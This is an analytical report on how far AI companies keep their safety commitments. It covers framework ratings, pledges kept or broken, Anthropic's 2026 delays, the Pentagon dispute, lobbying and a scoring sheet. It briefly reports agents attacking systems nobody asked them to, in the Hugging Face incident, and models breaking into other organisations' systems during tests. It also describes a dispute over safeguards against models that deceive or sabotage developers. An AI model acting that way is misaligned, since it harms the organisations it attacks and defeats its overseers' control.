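The non-profit SaferAI rates only the text of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas, which are how a company identifies risks, how it decides which are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who is in charge. Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth. Two more checked the results for consistency, and the team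 published its reasons for every score.

For its summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to June 3 on how nine companies performed on 37 indicators, from safety tests and whistleblower policies to lobbying and military contracts. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

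The table sets both ratings beside the White House study. A dash means that the company wasn't part of the exercise.

| Company | White House study (evidence to December 2024) | SaferAI (December 2025) | Future of Life Institute (summer 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
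| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| G42 | – | 24% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Magic | – | 11% | – |
| Naver | – | 10% | – |
| Zhipu | – | No framework | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | No framework | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | – | No framework | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | No framework | F (0.33) |

SaferAI's scores assess Anthropic's policy as it stood before the 2026 rewrite, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings, in July 2026. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

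The most useful result for a buyer is probably that a company that copied the best provision from each of its rivals would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by adopting provisions their rivals already have. The gap is widest in governance. Only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits.

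In the Index, the companies did worst on preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, where none got more than a D+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use, so a bank can't treat a C+ as the result of a product test.

### Why the ratings disagree

Anthropic scores 80% in one column and 34% in the next mainly because the standards differ. The White House researchers gave companies a point for meeting a minimum standard, while SaferAI compared them with industries that have managed deadly risks for decades and expected low scores.

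Ratings also depend on what they cover. Meta is slightly ahead of Google on SaferAI's list but well behind it in the Index. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework commits it to more explicit work on how disasters might happen, while Google's relies on phrases like "if deemed necessary". The Index also counts safety research and many other things. When its reviewers graded the frameworks alone, Google got a C and Meta a C-, so most of the gap in the Index comes from factors other than the frameworks.

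Some differences are harder to defend. The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu a D- for its safety framework, though Zhipu hasn't published one, and says the rating largely reflects Chinese regulation. Two of the 37 indicators also favour companies that cooperate with the institute. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether anyone at the company endorsed the October 2025 letter on superintelligence, which the institute organised. These two indicators won't move a grade far, but a reader who disagrees with the institute's politics may want to ignore them.

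Companies mostly reply that the raters can't see enough of what they do. Google DeepMind said its approach to safety went well beyond what the summer 2025 edition of the Index captured. That could be true. Stelling and colleagues concede that their method would score a company too low if its practices were better than its documents, and too high if it didn't follow through on what it wrote. The Index has the same weakness, because it has to assume that what companies officially report is true. In the 2026 survey, Google said it had fully implemented everything in its framework, but the institute's own summary lists the work as "in progress", and nobody outside Google can tell which is right.

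Other replies are more specific and more useful. The institute asked companies whether they had trained a model to excel at dangerous tasks before release, to see how much harm someone could do with it. OpenAI said it hadn't done this for GPT-5.5. Because outsiders can't get that model's weights, OpenAI instead tested "helpful-only" versions, which are trained to comply with requests they would normally refuse. It had done the extra training for a model whose weights it released publicly. That answer is specific enough for an expert to dispute, unlike a general assurance that safety comes first.

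Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three columns, though their order varies. Because the methods differ so much, this is decent evidence that both companies disclose more than their rivals. The small gap between them is only weak evidence that one discloses more than the other.

### Four promises checked one at a time

Google's founders included the phrase "Don't be evil" in a letter to investors in the company's 2004 prospectus. They said that doing good things for the world would serve shareholders better in the long run, even if the company gave up some short-term gains. That promise was too vague for anyone to prove that Google had broken it, but the same passage also said specifically that Google didn't accept payment for its search results or for inclusion in them. In 2012 Google began charging merchants to appear in its shopping search, which had been free. It labelled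 the listings as sponsored, so it could argue that they were advertisements. Critics who compared the policy with the letter thought it was exactly what the founders had ruled out.

In 2018 Google removed its motto, "Don't be evil," from the opening of its code of conduct but kept it in the last line. That year it also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it deleted that promise in February 2025.

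In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI much smarter than people. It set up a team for this, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that the team never received close to 20%.

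OpenAI later told US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. The 2023 announcement does leave room for work outside the team, but it named one research problem, and "safety" is a much larger category that could include filtering users' requests. The computing power being counted also changed, from what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 to the company's computing resources in general. The later version may be larger in total, but OpenAI hasn't published figures that would let anyone check whether it has kept either version. The original four years run until July 2027, so the promise isn't strictly overdue, but OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, which makes it harder to argue that the company is still on course to keep it.

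**The safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report, including safety evaluations, for each significant new model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without one. A six-page document followed on April 16 and a more detailed one on April 28. Google said that the first release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. But within days anyone with a free account could use the model without being able to read the safety results first, and calling the release experimental didn't reduce the risk to the public. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. On this evidence, Google kept its promise to the White House about a month late.

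**OpenAI's framework under SB 53.** In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

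OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, which it believed this one could not. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that ability and had relied on indirect ones. The state's attorney general hasn't publicly taken a side. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it released the model under a rule that outsiders understood differently and explained the rule only after they complained. It could easily have clarified the sentence before the launch.

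### Which pledges companies keep

Readers can compare different kinds of promise using the White House study and METR's lists. The figures cover only what companies have shown in public.

| Promise | Companies that have shown they kept it |
| --- | --- |
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Say what their models shouldn't be used for | 15 of 16 |
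| Publish a safety framework | 12 of 20 |
| Use a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |
| Publish a framework with thresholds and conditions for halting development and deployment | 6 of 20 |
| Share non-public information with governments | 2 of 16 |
| Test for every danger that the pledge lists | 2 of 16 |
| Give trust and safety teams real resources or authority | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

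Companies score best on pledges to do what they would have done anyway, such as saying what their models can do, which a developer has to do to win customers. They also score well on pledges that they can meet with one visible step. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute, but fewer than half could show that they used a forum to share information about risks.

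AI companies are worse at keeping pledges that take continuing effort or give somebody else a say. A company can join a consortium quickly, but a safety team with authority can delay its work every week. The two promises about resources and timing that were broken or kept late, OpenAI's on computing power and Google's on its report, fit this explanation because keeping them would have competed with the next product.

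Cost doesn't fully explain which promises companies kept. Paying outsiders to report faults in AI systems is fairly cheap and brings good publicity, yet companies averaged only 34% on that promise, and eight scored zero. They averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, which takes real engineering work. That average is inflated because companies that don't make images or sound automatically got full marks. But the eight companies that do make them still averaged about 84%, and six of them help run an industry coalition that sets a common standard for labelling content. A shared technical standard seems to make a promise easier to keep, perhaps because no company falls behind its competitors by adopting it.

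Part of the pattern comes from how researchers look for evidence. A published report is easy to find, while a private briefing to a government may leave no trace, so promises to publish will seem better kept than promises to act in private. This difference can't explain Zhipu's missing framework or the delay at Google, since both companies had promised a public document.

Past conduct provides the least evidence about the promise that matters most in a disaster, which is to stop if a model becomes too dangerous for its safeguards. A company can't break this promise until that happens, and several leading developers have changed it before anyone outside could see it tested. A long record of publishing reports on time is therefore good evidence that a company will publish the next one, but rather poor evidence that it would hold back a model it could sell.

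## What companies have given up for safety

In 2026 Anthropic held back models it could have sold, put off training its next one, and lost the US Defense Department as a customer. Acts like these are better evidence than a pledge if a careless company would not have done them. To judge that, a reader needs to know roughly what the company gave up each time and whether it would have done the same anyway for business reasons.

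### Mythos and other lost sales

Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei answered a critic in October by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. The most striking was to delay the general release of Mythos, a class of Claude models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had these models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners that defend against such attacks. Amodei wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

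Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, an average of about $10.9 billion every four months. If selling Mythos to everyone would have raised that by 10%, the four-month wait cost about $1.1 billion. The 10% is a guess, and the true figure could be much lower if Anthropic had no spare chips to run the models on. It spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, so a sceptic could say that it lacked the computing capacity to sell Mythos widely and presented the delay as a safety decision.

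But a company that was just short of chips would probably have raised the price and sold to whoever paid most. Anthropic chose its customers by what they would do with the models, which is harder to explain as ordinary business. The protection was temporary, though, and by October Anthropic itself said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

Other items on Amodei's list are more ambiguous. Anthropic turned away companies under Chinese control, which Amodei had earlier said cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. That is a large loss, but the policy also keeps Claude away from potential competitors and pleases officials in Washington. Amodei also said that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them in sales pitches. These safeguards annoy paying customers and mostly protect other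 people, so they are better evidence that Anthropic gave something up for safety than the safeguards a bank would want anyway.

### What the September letter promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He published it on September 12, 2026, six weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

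The plan was milder than the warning. Pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they were. Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed to only one of the plan's three steps, giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The other two steps, common limits among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments, depended on other people.

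This matches the prospectus, in which Anthropic was willing to host evaluators on its own but left wider pacing to the industry. So the September letter was more alarming than the filing but contained hardly any further commitments.

As it had promised, Anthropic had brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture by the end of November, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The fees are trivial for a company of this size. The more serious drawback is that evaluators with an employee's access may find something embarrassing, which is a bigger risk for a company with a lot to hide. But the evaluators can't block a release, which makes accepting them weaker evidence of a commitment to safety.

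### The delays announced in November

Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation and described steps that the company was taking on its own:

- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.
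- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.
- It was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months.

Johnson presents the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, which applies them to a model that Anthropic hasn't trained yet. The separate pause on releases has no end date, so it could be much shorter or much longer.

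Under the assumptions used earlier for a 90-day delay, launching a model 42 days late would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion if its growth fell by half, and $3.5 billion if growth stopped. The cost would be lower if the company made up some of the lost time before launch. The pause on releases could cost more per day because it delays finished models that customers would buy now.

Moving staff is cheap by comparison. Paying 150 people $2 million each a year would cost $300 million, less than two days of Anthropic's revenue. The company's main loss is the work they would have done on the next model.

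Investors didn't treat any of this as a sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so shareholders gained around $100 billion on paper, many times the revenue at stake. If investors reward a delay like this, a careless company has a reason to announce one too. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought about safety, and some buyers may have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

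### Whether Anthropic would have waited anyway

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". It is quite possible that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next six weeks refining them anyway. AI companies don't run their largest training jobs continuously, and outsiders can't see the schedule.

Others replied that Anthropic was also moving staff and tightening security, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The point about staff is stronger, since a company that was only filling a gap in its schedule had no need to take people off model-building indefinitely. The embedded evaluators could largely settle the matter by reporting whether the chips, data and code for the training run were ready in November, and a large investor should ask for that report.

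The timing also suited Anthropic politically. Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and they will be more receptive to a company that has just slowed down. Former allies were also attacking Anthropic's reputation. Amodei wouldn't necessarily object to this reading. In Part 2 he writes that Anthropic wants responsible practices to benefit the companies that adopt them, and that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he writes, other companies become more interested in that practice. If he is right, some of what looks like a sacrifice also helps Anthropic hire.

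Still, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this delay. It contains no promise to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, and Amodei describes American developers as rarely more than a few months apart. That Anthropic delayed anyway in November is some evidence that its leaders mean what they write, but the company is no more bound to delay next time. Amodei also repeats that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

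Amodei wrote that the company "recently decided" on the delay, but gave no date. If the company made the decision before November 18, when the registration statement took effect, buyers of the shares may have been entitled to know about it. They have little to complain about so far, because the price went up.

### How much time the delays buy

An act can cost a company a lot and still do little for the public. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, ran Anthropic's measures through its model, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the results:

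| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
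| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay sets Anthropic back only a few days because its research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably start in January with better methods than it had in November. A waiting period for every new model has a larger effect because each model helps to build the next, which is the process Amodei is worried about, and the lost time adds up.

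These numbers are rough. Lifland describes the uncertainty about the waiting periods as high and thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect of the training delay. The group also advocates pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. But its ranking of the measures seems sound. The delay that made the headlines has the smallest effect, while the 14-day wait, which costs Anthropic little in visible sales, could have several times as much. However, that estimate depends on Anthropic keeping up the wait for every model, and the company calls it an experiment.

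A delay can also be useful because of what the company does during it. If Anthropic's model weights are much harder to steal in January than in November, the six weeks were worth more than three days on a forecaster's timeline. Amodei says the company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Readers will learn something from whether the company starts on schedule and what evidence it publishes when it does.

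OpenAI has also slowed down, though under more pressure. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Almost any company would stop to find out how its agents had broken into another company's systems, so the pause doesn't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, criticized the summer's slowdowns more broadly, telling Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism also applies to Anthropic's November delays, which were voluntary but ad hoc.

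### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over two clauses. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence, drawing on the court's opinion:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
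| --- | --- |
| January | Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, orders it to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply chain risk |
| March 6 | The department orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
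| September 25 | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The courts have split. The appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. In August, however, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The exclusion remains in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing. Its petition argues that the appeals ruling gives the head of the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit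 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The contract itself was small. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million, a little over two days of revenue at the company's rate in the first half of 2026. The designation could cost Anthropic far more, because it also affects contractors that use Claude in the department's systems and, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus, may make other customers hesitate.

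Anthropic's refusal is one of the better pieces of evidence that its leaders are sincere. A company that cared only about sales would probably have accepted the clause and told the public that the law already forbids the worst uses. The refusal was very good publicity, since many of Anthropic's customers and employees dislike the idea of AI-run weapons, and the company could afford to lose one contract. But in February, with a stock-market listing only months away and the government threatening its business, Anthropic couldn't have known that the publicity would outweigh the damage.

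Anthropic refused to let a customer use its model in two particular ways, but that doesn't show that it would withhold a model from everyone because the model itself was dangerous.

The dispute also shows how safety terms can drive away a government buyer. A supplier that limits how a government may use its model keeps some of the control that the government wants for itself. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ability also lets a developer fix a dangerous model or cut off an abusive user, which a hospital might well want. Strict limits on use may conflict with complete sovereignty, so a ministry whose supplier promises both should find out before signing which one prevails.

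### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI announced in June that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, then postponed the listing in September. A private developer has no daily share price to worry about, so it may find it easier to hold back a product. If OpenAI gave up a large sum to keep that freedom, the postponement would belong in the same category as Anthropic's delays.

It is hard to credit OpenAI with giving something up for safety by postponing its listing, because it can still list later and can raise money privately in the meantime. There are also ordinary reasons to wait. SpaceX had already raised a huge sum from the public in June, and Anthropic was about to seek more. Some investors would have had to choose between Anthropic's shares and OpenAI's, and could have compared the two companies' accounts.

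A prospectus would also have required OpenAI to describe the Hugging Face breach, and what it had done since, in a document for which it is strictly liable. Waiting gives OpenAI time to fix the problem, or readers time to forget it. The company's own explanation wouldn't establish why it waited, because a company worried about demand would be reluctant to tell investors.

The postponement also leaves outsiders without a prospectus to check. If OpenAI wants the decision to count in its favour, it could publish its audited accounts anyway and disclose how much computing power its safety teams receive.

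### What employees risked

Employees know more than outsiders about how a company treats safety, so their public statements matter. In July, staff at several developers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios reported that OpenAI researcher Leo Gao compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Anthropic later said that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed the petition.

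The signatures show that worry about the speed of AI development extends beyond campaigners and people who write public letters, but they show little about any one company. The signers asked for coordination across the industry, so they didn't have to accuse their employers of anything. A junior employee at Anthropic risked very little by signing, because senior leaders there signed too.

Resigning costs more, because the employee gives up a salary and perhaps valuable shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over concerns about AI safety. On the day the company's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 protesters were calling for a ban on using AI to build ever more capable AI. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months, and that some of them argued it had pushed the whole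 industry closer to using AI in this way. A few days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Coxon's departure is good evidence of Coxon's sincerity but weaker evidence about Anthropic, because a person can resign over strategy, including whether a developer should race at all, even when the company is doing everything it promised. A resignation letter is more useful to a buyer or investor if it cites something more specific, such as a test the company skipped or a warning managers overruled.

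### Whether the lobbying matches the letters

Anthropic's main reason for not slowing down further is that careless rivals would carry on. A law that also bound those rivals would remove that reason. A company that says it would slow down if everyone else did should therefore want such a law, including the parts that cost it money. Its lobbying is a useful test of whether it means this, although a company may also support rules because they hurt its competitors more than itself, as David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing.

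| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Endorsed it in September 2025, before it passed | Asked the governor in August 2025 to treat companies as compliant if they joined a European or federal scheme |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Took no position in June 2025, when a co-founder worried that it was too broad; welcomed it once the governor had signed | Welcomed it once the governor had signed |
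| Federal law overriding state laws | Opposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025; circulated a bill in 2026 that would have overridden some of them | Asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state laws |

Anthropic deserves some credit for endorsing SB 53 when the bill could still have failed. A company gives up nothing by welcoming a law after the governor has signed it. But SB 53 was fairly easy for Anthropic to support, because it mostly required things the company already did.

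The federal bill is a harder test, and at first Anthropic did badly on it. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarises its terms, which differ a good deal from what Amodei proposed six weeks later:

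| | Leaked draft, October 2026 | Part 2, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the government could block a model | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | When the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public, including during training and internal use |
| Who tests | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the companies may pay | Government agencies or organisations they license, plus evaluators embedded in the companies |
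| State laws | Overrides some of them | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

The word "imminent" matters most because a government that has to wait until a disaster is imminent will often be too late to prevent it. Amodei had warned in September that companies needed time well before that point. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and thought it arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was.

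Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, partly because the ideas in the September letter were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted the reply and found it unsatisfying, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would settle for. That seems right, because a private draft written to become law is better evidence of a company's minimum demands than a public essay.

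After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Part 2 is tougher on nearly every point. In it, Amodei also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause, and says that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. That position could cost Anthropic a lot of money, and few companies lobby for it. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with the passages on liability and state laws in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but still judged Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

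A sceptic would say that Anthropic changed its position because it got caught. Amodei says it had asked for the strictest rules that could realistically pass. Both may be true, and the midterm elections changed what could pass. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he conceded on December 7 that the company shouldn't have presented the draft as a complete bill and that its clause on state laws was too broad. He also promised that Anthropic would support his five principles in state and federal bills, and said this would soon become clear.

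Readers can check that promise against bills such as one proposed in Massachusetts, which would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI over the bill.

Political donations are a further check, because election spending affects which bills pass. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. The group chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. OpenAI publicly welcomed the act a month later. The donations were personal, so they don't prove that the company's welcome was insincere, but an official who hears OpenAI praise a safety law should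 know about them.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift fits the company's public letters, though it equalled only about 12 hours of its revenue at the time. Public First Action is a non-profit that generally doesn't have to disclose its donors, unlike Leading the Future, which must report them to the Federal Election Commission. The gift is public because Anthropic announced it.

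## Scoring a company and writing its claims into a contract

A reader who has followed a company's filings, pledges and lobbying may know that it endorsed one safety law, circulated a weak draft of another, and published a framework that it later rewrote. A scoring sheet lists these facts together and shows which ones are missing. Somebody still has to decide what earns a point, but a colleague can dispute a particular decision instead of a general impression.

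The sheet below has eight criteria. Outside enforcement and the authority to stop a release help show whether a pledge is binding. Resources, testing and the company's record help show whether the company carries it out. The company's lobbying and the sacrifices it accepts are the best evidence outsiders have of its sincerity. The eighth criterion, specific wording, matters for all of these questions.

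### The scoring sheet

| Criterion | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific wording | Only general promises | Some promises that outsiders can check, but the company judges when it must stop | Someone else judges when it must stop | The dated text of the framework |
| Outside enforcement | Nobody can enforce the promises, though some people may sue over false statements | An outsider can enforce some safety promises | An outsider can also defend the body that may stop a release | A statute, contract, charter or agreement with a regulator |
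| Authority to stop a release | Only management has it | A separate body has it in some cases | A separate body has it in every case | The charter or the body's written powers |
| Identifiable resources | No separate staff or budget | An occasional figure for staff, money or computing | Regular figures, with a definition and a share of the total | Accounts or figures that an outsider has checked |
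| Independent testing | Only the company tests | Outsiders test but can't delay a release | Outsiders can delay a release and publish what they find | The testers' contract and report |
| Record of compliance | A main promise is broken or long overdue | The company kept some promises and broke or weakened others | It kept the main ones on time | The original pledge and dated evidence |
| Costs accepted | Only acts that a careless company would also have done | One costly act that a careless company would probably have avoided | Several such acts, of different kinds | Accounts, contracts or court records |
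| Consistent lobbying | It tries to escape rules that resemble its own pledges | It supports some such rules and weakens others | It supports them before they pass, including the expensive parts | Letters to officials, draft bills and donation records |

A zero needs evidence, such as a text that falls short or a deadline that the company missed. If the documents that would settle the matter aren't public, the entry is "unknown".

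These scores for December 2026 are an illustration of the method, not a rating:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Zhipu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific wording | 1: its reports have deadlines, but its promise to delay depends on rivals | 1: it has thresholds but judges them itself | 0: it makes general promises and has no published framework |
| Outside enforcement | 1: California can enforce its compliance framework but not its voluntary policy | 2: California can enforce its framework, and two attorneys general can defend its safety committee | 0: its Seoul pledge is voluntary |
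| Authority to stop a release | 1: the board and the trust must approve only some risk reports | 2: the foundation's committee can halt any release | Unknown: it hasn't said publicly who decides |
| Identifiable resources | 1: it moved more than 100 people to safety and security but publishes no budget | Unknown: it publishes no figures for safety computing | Unknown: its prospectus gives no amount for safety |
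| Independent testing | 1: outside evaluators have access but can't block a release | 1: outsiders have tested its models but can't block a release | Unknown: no outside test for severe risks is public |
| Record of compliance | 1: it published its framework but dropped its firm promise to pause | 1: it published its framework but never showed the computing it had promised | 0: its framework is almost two years late |
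| Costs accepted | 2: it held back Mythos and refused the Pentagon's terms | 0: it paused training only after a breach | Unknown: there is no public case either way |
| Consistent lobbying | 1: it endorsed SB 53 but circulated a weak federal bill | 0: it asked for relief from state laws | Unknown: its dealings with officials aren't public |
| Total | 9 | 7, with one unknown | 0, with five unknowns |

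The order depends on what the scorer does with the unknowns and how much weight each criterion gets. The percentages below are shares of the points available under each method:

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Zhipu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknowns count as zero | 56.3% | 43.8% | 0% |
| Unknowns left out | 56.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Unknowns count as zero, enforcement counts double | 55.6% | 50.0% | 0% |
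| Unknowns left out, enforcement counts double | 55.6% | 56.3% | 0% |
| Every unknown turns out to deserve 2 points | 56.3% | 56.3% | 62.5% |

OpenAI leads Anthropic only in the fourth row, by less than one percentage point, and that lead depends on OpenAI's score of 2 for enforcement. A stricter scorer would give it 1, because the attorneys general can protect the safety committee's power but can't make the committee use it. Anthropic would then lead in all the first four rows. A more lenient scorer might give OpenAI 1 for lobbying, because it welcomed New York's RAISE Act, though only after the governor signed it. OpenAI would then lead whenever the unknowns are left out, with or without the double weight. A buyer should treat the two companies as tied and look at the rows where they differ.

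Zhipu comes last in the first four rows and first in the fifth. That doesn't mean it is likely to be the safest of the three, but a score of zero on three criteria out of eight is little evidence about the other five, so it is more honest to give a range. Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, PitchBook, a financial data company, scored Anthropic's governance at 8 but gave a range of 5.5 to 8.5, because outsiders didn't yet know whether the founders would keep control or what would happen to the trust. On the sheet above, Anthropic has 9 points, OpenAI between 7 and 9, and Zhipu between 0 and 10. A ministry that wants to buy from Zhipu can narrow that range by asking for five documents.

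The total has two other weaknesses. The criteria overlap, so Zhipu loses points under both wording and record for its missing framework. A high score in one row can also make up for a low score in another. For example, a company that has given up large sales may still have nobody who can overrule its chief executive. A buyer who cares about having such a person should set a minimum score for that row instead of relying on the total, and should choose the minimum and the weights before filling in any scores.

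### Errors of assessment

Scorers can easily penalise companies for disclosing more. Outsiders know that Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests because Anthropic reviewed its test runs and reported what it found. A rival that did no such review would have a cleaner record. The sheet above has a similar fault, since it gives OpenAI a zero for costs accepted but gives Zhipu an "unknown" because less is known about it.

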